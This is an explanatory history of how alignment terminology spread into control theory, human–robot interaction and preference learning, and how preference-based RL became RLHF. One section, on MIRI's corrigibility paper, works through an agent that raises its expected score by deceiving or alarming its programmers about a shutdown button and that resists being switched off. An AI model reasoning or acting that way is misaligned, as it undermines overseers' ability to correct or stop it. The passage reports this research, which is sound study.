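# How alignment vocabulary spread into robotics, control and preference learning

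## What did these fields study before they spoke of alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its users, designers or society intend. AI researchers began to use the word regularly around 2014. It has since spread into older fields, including control theory, human–robot interaction (HRI) and preference elicitation, which had their own ways of working on parts of the problem.

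Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a robot arm. Control theorists ask which inputs will make the system behave well, as measured by a given cost. To heat a room, an engineer might define the cost as the squared gap between the actual and desired temperatures, plus some multiple of the energy used, and then work out the heater settings that keep the total low. Most of the theory deals with how to compute the best inputs once the engineer has chosen the cost, and whether the system stays stable when the engineer's model of it is slightly wrong.

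HRI researchers design and study robots that work with or around people, including how robots can learn from those people and cooperate with them. The subject had its own research meeting by November 2002. *AAAI-2002 Fall Symposium Series*, by Ohsawa, McBurney and colleagues, lists it among the five symposia that the American AI society AAAI held that autumn, along with one on inferring the intent of users, teams and adversaries. Much of the field's evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers teach a robot or share a task with it. A robot arm that takes the lowest-energy path to a cup may frighten the person sitting next to it, and its cost function won't account for that until someone notices the problem and adds a term.

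Preference elicitation studies what to ask a person before making a decision on their behalf. A travel program cannot have a customer rank ten thousand itineraries, so it needs a few questions whose answers are enough for a good recommendation. A question's value depends on how it affects the decision, so a question is useless if the customer would end up on the same flight whatever the answer.

The textbook problem in control theory takes the objective as given, but some researchers also studied how to find objectives. Work on preference elicitation aimed to find out what people want. Control theorists studied inverse optimal control, the problem of finding the objective for which an observed controller is optimal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had helped to found a branch of AI that infers objectives from behaviour. Russell therefore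 overstated the gap in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, a publishing platform run by the Spanish bank BBVA, which argued that AI, economics, statistics, control theory and operations research have little to say about "how to identify the purposes we really desire" because they assume that somebody has already put the objective into the machine.

### Reward, cost, utility and policy

These fields have different words for how good something is. A *reward function* scores states or actions, and a learning system is designed to collect as much reward as it can. Control theorists prefer a *cost*, which is a reward with a minus sign in front, and the controller is designed to keep it low. *Utility* is the economists' word for a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the system might be in.

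Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace where the terms came from. "Reward" goes back to psychologists' experiments on animal learning. The mathematics that reinforcement learning uses to maximise reward came from optimal control, and it is older than reinforcement learning itself. Its centrepiece is the Bellman equation of 1957:

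V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if the system acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a robot earns 10 for moving onto its charging dock and nothing for any other move, and γ is 0.9, the square next to the dock has a value of 10, the square behind that one 9, and the next 8.1. The best policy is to move towards higher values.

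"Value" in this equation means a forecast of reward, whereas in "value alignment" it means something a person cares about, or a moral principle. Lambert warns in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook, that papers on learning from human feedback use both senses without always separating them.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also see a difference between control and preference learning, despite the shared equations. In a control problem, success has a definite meaning, such as using the least energy over a run, and a best behaviour exists. Human preferences drift over time and differ between people, and a model of them has no such optimum. Lambert and colleagues consider the move from control to language the main risk in learning human preferences for language models, because the optimisation methods stayed much the same while the objective became vague. This slightly overstates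 the contrast. The engineer who decided how many units of energy a degree of discomfort is worth was also expressing a preference, probably without consulting the people in the room, although that engineer could check the resulting temperature with a thermometer.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

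Ng and Russell began by working out every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the policy's action in every state must lead, on average, to next states worth at least as much as those any other action would lead to. Far too many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere meets it for any policy, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To narrow the choice, they preferred reward functions that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This turns the search into a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. They admitted that this was a heuristic, and the reward with the widest margin may not be the one the person had in mind.

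In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng took a more practical approach, using driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, so that only a short list of weights is unknown. For a driver, the features might be speed, distance to the car in front and time spent on the hard shoulder. Their method can match the expert's performance without recovering the expert's true weights, which is enough for copying a skill but less suited to learning what somebody wants. Much of the later work on "value alignment" in robotics estimates weights of this kind, for one task and one person.

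*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out other limits of demonstrations. Someone has to be able to do the task well, and it is then hard for the machine to outperform that person. People also often behave differently from how they would want a machine to behave. For example, a driver who tailgates may want a cautious self-driving car. Asking people to judge behaviour avoids some of these problems. TAMER, a 2009 system, learned from a human trainer's scores. Starting in 2011, researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning used comparisons between behaviours.

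### Inferring utilities from choices

Psychologists and statisticians had worked out how to turn comparisons into numbers long before that. Economists got their method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility.

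Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to partial recovery, and partial recovery to no change. A doctor can set the utility of full recovery at 1 and of no change at 0, then ask what chance of full recovery, with no change otherwise, would be as good as a guaranteed partial recovery. If the patient answers 70%, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7. A treatment with a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of no change has an expected utility of 0.6, so this one answer is enough to show that the doctor should recommend the guaranteed partial recovery.

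Real people do not answer so steadily. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone addressed this in 1927 in "A Law of Comparative Judgment". He supposed that each thing a person judges produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a fixed average. The person picks whichever thing makes the stronger impression at the time. The closer two things' averages are, the more often the person's choice between them changes, so the frequency of these changes measures the distance between the averages.

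In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that does the same job with simpler arithmetic. If option A has utility u(A) and option B has utility u(B), then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(u(A)) / [ exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) ]

where exp(u) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. Take utilities of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and 7.39 divided by 10.11 is 0.73. The person chooses the first option 73% of the time. Thurstone's model gives 76% for the same two utilities, if both impressions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

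Only the gap between the utilities matters in this formula, so utilities of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Researchers usually work backwards, estimating the gap from observed choices. If someone picks A over B in 73 of 100 trials, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The model also makes testable predictions. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time. The model can't fit a person who mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three utilities can produce that pattern.

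Doubling every von Neumann–Morgenstern utility leaves the person's choices between gambles unchanged, but doubling every Bradley–Terry utility raises a 73% chance of choosing one option over another to 88%. The size of Bradley–Terry utilities therefore depends on both how strongly the person prefers an option and how consistently they choose, and the two can't be separated from the choices alone.

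### Where the word "alignment" came from

Histories of alignment usually start with an essay that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published in *Science* in 1960. He warned that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it is running, they need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener did not call this alignment. He had helped build the mathematics of control, so the oldest well-known statement of the problem came from one of the fields that later took up the word.

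The phrase "value alignment" was in print by 2002. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party delegates work to another with different aims and has to design incentives that reconcile them. They replaced the human agent with a technological artefact that can sense and do only a few things, and proved that the conditions for trust between user and artefact can always be created. The proceedings of the same symposium, AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, also contain a paper that applies "Lyapunov design", a control-theory method for proving that a system settles down safely, to reinforcement learning. Value alignment and control theory then had little to do with each other for another twelve years.

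The word caught on in late 2014. On 14 November, Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate around people. Russell's argument was about optimisation in general. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, including one that people may care about. The heater from earlier would do this if its cost function left out energy. Russell also sketched a remedy on Edge, the website that carried the essay, that is close to preference elicitation on a very large scale. The machine would start with very broad assumptions about what human values might be, be averse to risk, and learn what people want before doing anything serious.

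The other early user was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned about AI more capable than humans. Its researchers had called their subject "Friendly AI". MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their 2014 paper on corrigibility introduced the term "AI alignment problem". They add that others had called the problem the "control problem", a name unrelated to control theory.

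MIRI's research agenda, published in December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", has a better claim than *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) to be where the institute adopted "aligned" as a term. The version of *Corrigibility* that AAAI published in January 2015 uses "aligned" as an ordinary adjective, describing a system whose interests "aren't aligned with the programmers'" and one "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". It does not contain the phrase "alignment problem". MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced *Corrigibility* on 18 October 2014, described corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research". One contributor to the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that drafts of the agenda still had "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

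Who proposed the term is less clear. The same contributor remembers Russell suggesting it to MIRI. Another contributor asked Russell about this at an event, and he denied coining it.

Russell and MIRI did not mean quite the same thing by "alignment", either. According to the same discussion, MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that people would not think learning human values was the whole problem. The corrigibility paper covers another part of the problem. It calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it, and studies a simple case in which an agent that maximises expected utility has a shutdown button.

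As a made-up example, suppose the agent scores 10 if it carries on working and 4 if the programmers shut it down, and they press the button half the time. Its expected score is 7. If it can deceive them into pressing the button only 10% of the time, but doing so lowers its score for working to 9, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it does better by deceiving them. Raising the score for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent then expects 15 if it leaves the programmers alone, but 18.9 if it alarms them into pressing the button 90% of the time, even if this also lowers its score for working to 9. If shutdown scores exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by encouraging or preventing it. But Soares and colleagues show that a general version of this balancing has another flaw, because an agent built that way will not give up even the smallest amount of its score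 to make the machines it builds obey the button too.

They also doubt that uncertainty about human values, the core of Russell's remedy, would be enough. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and left to work out what provides it. The agent would look into whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist being switched off.

### Relabelling, extension or import

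When a field adopts a new term, its researchers may be doing one of three things. In *relabelling*, they give the same problem a new name and study it with the same methods, as when a control theorist replaces "cost design" with "alignment" in an abstract and proves the same theorem. In an *extension*, they apply an older method to a new kind of system or data, such as fitting the Bradley–Terry model to judgements of chatbot answers. In an *import*, they take up a question or method that the field did not have before the new vocabulary arrived. The shutdown problem would be an import for most control theorists, because an ordinary controller switches off when someone cuts the power, and its designer has no reason to model how the controller's actions affect whether anyone will cut it.

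Telling these apart means comparing work from before and after the new word, and asking whether the problem, the mathematics, the people and the cited predecessors stayed the same. The answers will not always agree. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for such methods since their use on language models, seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related. They attribute this mainly to RLHF having come to work through engineering. Missing citations show who was reading whom, but they are poor evidence that a problem is new. Finding the same people in both periods is also poor evidence that the problem is the same, since researchers can change subjects. Russell worked on inferring rewards in 2000 and was writing about machines with an irreversible effect on humanity by 2014.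 The problem and the mathematics therefore deserve more weight than the people and the citations, and the problem deserves the most, because an equation can stay the same while what it represents changes. For example, a Bradley–Terry utility fitted to one person's choices describes that person, but one fitted to the pooled choices of many paid raters may not describe anyone in particular.

It also matters which meaning of alignment a field took up. Students in Stanford's reinforcement learning course now learn several. Hu (2026), in *Value Alignment*, defines the problem as designing AI agents that do what we really want, and distinguishes what people intend, what they prefer, what would be in their interest and what is morally right. A robot that has learned exactly how its owner trades speed against comfort is aligned with the owner's preferences, but it may still block the pavement for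 everyone else.

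## How did preference-based reinforcement learning come to be called RLHF?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a system's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The system is then trained to score well with that model. Robotics researchers were using much the same method by 2011, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). The abbreviation RLHF came into use about ten years later, in papers on language models, and researchers stopped citing some of the older work.

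### Scores from a trainer

Researchers asked people for rewards before they began asking for comparisons. In 2001 Charles Isbell and colleagues had an agent in an online chat room learn how to behave from its users' feedback. The users gave less feedback over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) returned to this problem.

In W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER (2009), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes each signal as −1, 0 or 1. TAMER fits a model that predicts the signal for every action in every state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Because people need a moment to react, TAMER also has to work out which earlier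 action a signal was about.

TAMER does not plan ahead, because it assumes that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the trainer rewards only immediate results. For example, if a robot has to step around a table to reach a door, a trainer who approves only when it gets to the door gives no feedback on the sideways step.

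MacGlashan and colleagues questioned a different assumption, that feedback on an action stays the same whatever the agent has already learned. Someone training a dog, for example, stops praising it for sitting once it always sits. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. If sitting is worth 10 and the usual behaviour is worth 6, the feedback should be about 4, falling to 0 once the agent sits every time.

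### Rankings from an expert

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small robots. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and small manufacturing differences between the robots make the simulations unreliable. An expert can't easily demonstrate the right behaviour either, because nobody knows in advance what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed. But an expert can usually tell which of two runs went better, and the method needs only these comparisons from the expert.

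The robot runs its current policy, and the expert ranks that run against earlier ones. The software fits a formula that scores runs consistently with the ranking, then uses that formula to choose a promising new policy for the robot to try next.

The software scores each run by a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in each kind of situation, as its sensors and motors recorded it. It fits this formula by looking for small weights that put each run at least 1 point above every run the expert ranked lower, with a penalty for any shortfall.

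Suppose there are only two situations, facing a wall and facing open floor. The robot spends 70% of one run facing a wall and 20% of another, and the expert prefers the second run. Weights of −1 for the wall and +1 for open floor give the two runs scores of −0.4 and 0.6, exactly 1 apart. The software can now score runs that the expert has never seen. It randomly changes the best policy so far, tries the variants, and keeps the one with the highest score, including a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

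Akrour and colleagues tested this in a simulator, with a program playing the expert. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average. A search that used the expert's preferences directly, without a learned score, needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score made the search about ten times faster. These figures are weak evidence of how many rankings a real person would have to give, because people can contradict themselves or get bored and the program did neither.

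In the paper, Akrour and colleagues linked their method to control theory by describing it as a variant of inverse optimal control in which the robot demonstrates and the expert only says "better" or "worse".

Cheng and colleagues (2011) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, published in the same volume of conference proceedings. They used preferences between actions rather than whole runs. Their system tries the actions available in a state, follows each one to see the outcome, and learns to rank them. They presented this as a first step towards joining reinforcement learning with preference learning, which had been a separate branch of machine learning.

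The name settled quickly. *APRIL* (2012), the next paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, already uses "preference-based RL" in its abstract, and Johannes Fürnkranz, Cheng and others put the full phrase in a title the same year. By 2017 the two groups had come together on a survey of preference-based RL methods, led by Christian Wirth with Akrour and Fürnkranz among his three co-authors.

### Clips of Atari games

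In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to deep neural networks. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two of Akrour's papers, *APRIL* and a sequel from 2014. Those papers dealt with small problems, in which a robot had at most four degrees of freedom and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom, and with Atari games without hand-made features.

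Their procedure has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from what the policy has done, each one or two seconds long. A person marks which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
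3. A neural network learns from these answers to predict a reward for every step.

The third part uses the Bradley–Terry model, with each clip's total predicted reward as its utility. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers a predicted 73% chance to 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *APRIL* had a more careful rule, based on how useful an answer was likely to be. Christiano and colleagues considered that approach ideal but left it for later.

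Most of the judges were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. They typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours per task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, the results were more mixed. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it did better than a comparable agent trained on the game's own score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars it had to overtake. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so the differences between tasks may be partly luck.

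The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function, and gave the feedback for these themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

The reward network needed new human feedback throughout training. When it learned only from clips collected at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

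Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that there was little point in reducing the feedback much further. Akrour (2024) disagrees in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk on the state of PbRL. Akrour considers it unrealistic to ask for the 500 or more answers that deep PbRL needs, which is orders of magnitude more than older methods needed. Spreading the work over several contractors also defeats the purpose if the aim is to suit one user. Christiano and colleagues had a partial answer to the complaint about numbers. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments had, but short clips are so quick to judge that the human time rose less than tenfold.

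The 2017 paper already uses the vocabulary of alignment. Its introduction attributes recent worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" to the difficulty of writing down a reward function, and cites Russell. The method therefore had an alignment motive more than four years before it was called RLHF.

### From games to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method, which they called "reward learning", to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. People picked the best of four possible continuations of a text. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach the model a style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive writing. People preferred its descriptive writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

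A language model can raise its score by drifting into strange text that the reward model has never seen and misjudges. To limit this, Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, following work by Natasha Jaques and others on music and dialogue:

reward used in training = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the text now / its probability under the original model)

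If training has made a reply 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6. With a β of 0.1, for example, the reply loses 0.46 points, so its score from the reward model has to be at least that much higher for the change to be worthwhile.

The penalty's effect showed clearly when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, but left the penalty pulling the model towards natural language. By morning the model was writing fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind labellers had been told to rate lowest.

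Summarising was harder. After 60,000 choices by labellers, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labellers liked this, apparently because copying is quick to check and rarely introduces errors. The researchers wanted something else, and when picking the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, they agreed with the labellers 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

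Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much of their effort into this problem. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and collected their judgements in large batches so that they could check them. Labellers then agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, beat the summaries people had written for their own posts 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate such summaries did so 43% of the time.

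Stiennon and colleagues traced the reward model in their summarization work to "learning to rank", a branch of machine learning that puts search results in order. They mentioned feedback for agents in simulated environments only as a related line of research. In their 2011 work with robots, Akrour and colleagues had also named learning to rank as an inspiration, and they took their fitting software from that field.

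### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything that a user might type. The result was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and the procedure again has three steps:

1. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
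2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, which gives between six and 36 pairs. A reward model learns to predict which response in each pair they preferred. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model from the first step writes responses to about 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to score better with the reward model. Ziegler's penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

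Some of the model's other skills got worse in the third step, so the researchers mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, which reversed most of the decline. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

| | Maze robot (2011) | Atari and simulated robots (2017) | InstructGPT (2022) |
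|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A program playing one expert | Contractors, sometimes the researchers | About 40 contractors |
| What they compare | Whole runs | Clips of one or two seconds | Whole responses to the same prompt |
| What the software learns | Weights that give a run a score | A neural network that scores each step | A neural network that scores a whole response |
| How the policy improves | Random changes, keeping the best | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
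| Amount of feedback | 39 policies, on average, to reach the goal | 700 comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per game | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

The central idea stayed the same through both moves. A person compares pieces of behaviour, a learned score predicts the comparisons, and the score then replaces the person for most of the training. InstructGPT also kept the 2017 method of fitting the score, since its reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to every pair in a ranking. Akrour's earlier software had used a fixed margin instead of probabilities.

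In other respects InstructGPT is closer to the maze robot than to the Atari agents. Its reward model scores a complete response, much as Akrour's formula scored a complete run. Each episode is one prompt and one response, so InstructGPT doesn't have to learn how an action now affects its situation many steps later, the problem that makes most reinforcement learning difficult.

Researchers also began using demonstrations again. Akrour and colleagues had done without them because an expert can't show a swarm robot what to do. But a contractor can easily write a good answer to a question, and training a model to imitate those answers gives it a much better starting point than an Atari agent, which begins by acting randomly.

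### Dating the name

Kaufmann and colleagues write in their 2023 survey, published in a journal in 2025, that researchers coined "RLHF" as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning" (PbRL), and that the two terms meant the same thing at first. They cite three sources, one from 2021 and two from 2022.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* in December 2021. The paper compares ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless, including the use of preference models, another name for reward models. Askell and colleagues wrote that such models could be used for "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)", citing the 2017 Atari paper. They did not present the term as new. The InstructGPT paper, published in March 2022, used the abbreviation throughout.

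*B-Pref* (2021) also fits these dates. This set of benchmark tasks was published one month before Askell's paper. It has "preference-based reinforcement learning" in its title and treats Christiano's method as the standard example.

Phrases close to "reinforcement learning from human feedback" were in use before the abbreviation. In 2013 a workshop at a European machine learning conference had the title "Reinforcement Learning from Generalized Feedback". Researchers who worked on TAMER wrote about "reinforcement learning from human reward", which was still a section heading in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2017 Christiano and colleagues mentioned experiments "involving reinforcement learning from actual human feedback". They were describing TAMER, COACH and a system for controlling a prosthetic arm, which they said were less similar to their own algorithm than the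 work on preferences was.

Kaufmann's dates therefore hold for RLHF as the name of a particular method, with an abbreviation and a standard citation. Somebody probably wrote "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a plain description well before 2021, since the wording is so obvious.

Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that papers on RLHF cite Christiano's 2017 paper as the founding work even though, they say, Christiano and colleagues "themselves are using the term PbRL". The second claim is not quite right, because the phrase "preference-based reinforcement learning" occurs in the 2017 paper only in the titles of works in its reference list. The paper's own terms were "human preferences" and "human feedback", which made it easy for later writers to classify it under either name.

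### Is RLHF the broader term?

Kaufmann and colleagues treat PbRL as a part of RLHF. PbRL covers four of the ten kinds of feedback they classify, all of them comparisons: choices between two behaviours, rankings of several behaviours, preferences between states, and preferences between actions. Judgements of a single thing, such as "good" or "7 out of 10", belong to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a term that Christiano introduced in 2016 and that is now rare. RLHF includes all of these, as well as corrections, advice about which action to take, comments in ordinary language, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression.

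Kaufmann and colleagues say openly that this definition is their own reading of how people use the terms, and it has some odd results. InstructGPT did much to spread the name RLHF, but its reward model learned entirely from rankings, which the narrower term "PbRL" already covers. TAMER's scores count as RLHF under this definition, but the survey gives TAMER little space because it concentrates on methods that learn a reward model and don't need a person to be constantly present. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention researchers who reserve "PbRL" for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, without a reward function. That usage would exclude the 2011 paper by Akrour and colleagues, whose method learned a score first.

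The name depends more on the application than on the type of feedback. Researchers who train simulated robots often still say PbRL, as in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *PB$^2$* (2025). Akrour writes "PbRL a.k.a. RLHF" and adds that the second name is mostly for language models.

### Which papers survived the change of name

Christiano and colleagues listed ten earlier papers on learning from ratings or rankings, including the one from 2011, and explained in detail how their method differed from Akrour's. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues credit RLHF to Christiano's and Stiennon's papers and cite nothing by Akrour, Cheng, Wirth, Isbell or Knox. Their reference list also omits Bradley and Terry, although the reward model relies on their formula, but it includes MIRI's *Corrigibility*.

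The most likely explanation is that researchers cited their own previous papers. Paul Christiano is an author of the 2017 Atari paper, both papers on fine-tuning and summarising text, and the InstructGPT paper. Dario Amodei is an author of the first three and of Askell's paper. The Atari paper had summed up the older work, so a team that included people who wrote it had little reason to cite anything earlier. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned "a long history of work" on learning rewards from people, but cited none of it from before 2017 at that point in their paper.

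Recent accounts of RLHF include TAMER and COACH again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, describes TAMER as one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), a paper on human–robot interaction, states that many RLHF systems have incorporated algorithms such as TAMER and COACH. These accounts make the two systems more central than the technical history supports. Modern RLHF learns from comparisons, as Akrour's method did, and Christiano and colleagues said they were following Akrour's approach. The word "feedback" suits TAMER's scores better than it suits rankings, so the new name may have drawn attention to TAMER and away from PbRL.

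Kaufmann and colleagues are an exception, since they trace modern RLHF to the two papers of 2011. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both their survey and Cheng's paper.

### A new name for an extended method

RLHF was a new name for the same core method as PbRL, but the name changed after the method had been extended in two ways. Christiano and colleagues extended it from small problems to deep networks, and later OpenAI teams extended it from games to language. Each extension added techniques that the 2011 papers lacked, such as the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

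The alignment vocabulary had more effect on what researchers wanted the method for. Lambert's textbook describes a change around 2018, when researchers began using reward models to study alignment as well as to solve reinforcement learning problems. They now had to decide what judges should do when goals conflict, a question that had never come up with maze runs. Ouyang and colleagues adopted Askell's three criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and had to decide which came first when a user asked for something harmful. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and left this mismatch for future work.

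Researchers who still use the name PbRL mostly work on its original problem of teaching a machine what one person wants with as few questions as possible. Akrour is now applying it to farming, where software would learn how a particular farmer weighs harvest size against water and fertiliser use. Akrour expects 500 questions to be too many for this.

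## How did language models change the questions in preference learning?

Before about 2020, researchers in preference learning mostly wanted to teach a robot or a game-playing program a long sequence of actions while asking a person as few questions as possible. With language models, the sequences became simpler and researchers had the money to ask far more questions. They then put more effort into studying whether they could trust the learned reward and what people's answers mean.

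Two surveys show the change. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the field just before it was applied to language models. Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed it again once language models had become its best-known use, but they still concentrated on control tasks, so comparing the two surveys probably understates the change.

### Few questions about long runs

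Most of the practical applications Wirth and colleagues found were in robotics and board games. In one, a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting or running. In another, people re-ranked a simulated robot's planned movements for tasks such as carrying a glass of water near a laptop. On standard small test problems, the best methods needed only 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy.

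Much of the 2017 survey is about choosing which questions to ask an expert. A simulator can easily produce another run, but a person's time is scarce, yet many algorithms had the expert judge every run. Others picked the question whose answer was likely to change the software's estimates most. Large numbers of preferences were acceptable when they required no new work from experts. One chess program learned from 2.12 million preferences, which its developers extracted from experts' notes in existing databases of games.

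The software also had to work out which actions led to the person's preference, a problem known as credit assignment. If someone prefers one 200-step run to another, only three of the steps may have made the difference. Credit assignment is harder when the runs start in different places, because the person may be reacting to the starting point. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that handled such comparisons. They suggested using the *advantage* of each action, which measures how good the action is relative to what the situation allowed.

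Researchers still want to learn preferences from fewer questions. Efficiency remains a main theme of *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, and Kaufmann and colleagues call it vital. But some of the efficiency gains they describe come from language models. A model that has learned to complete a sentence about Frank, who was mad that his vacuum robot broke the vase, has already learned that people dislike broken vases. Developers can start with such a model when they build a reward model, instead of training one from scratch.

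### A whole reply as one action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can treat each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state, with a reward at the end. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a simpler view, in which the whole reply is one action with a single score. This is a *contextual bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, where one pull doesn't affect the next.

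The bandit view removes most of what made the robot problems hard. The system has no unknown physics to explore, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. However, a robot's reward model can guide learning by giving partial rewards to steps that often occur in preferred runs. The bandit view loses this guidance because it gives each reply only a single score.

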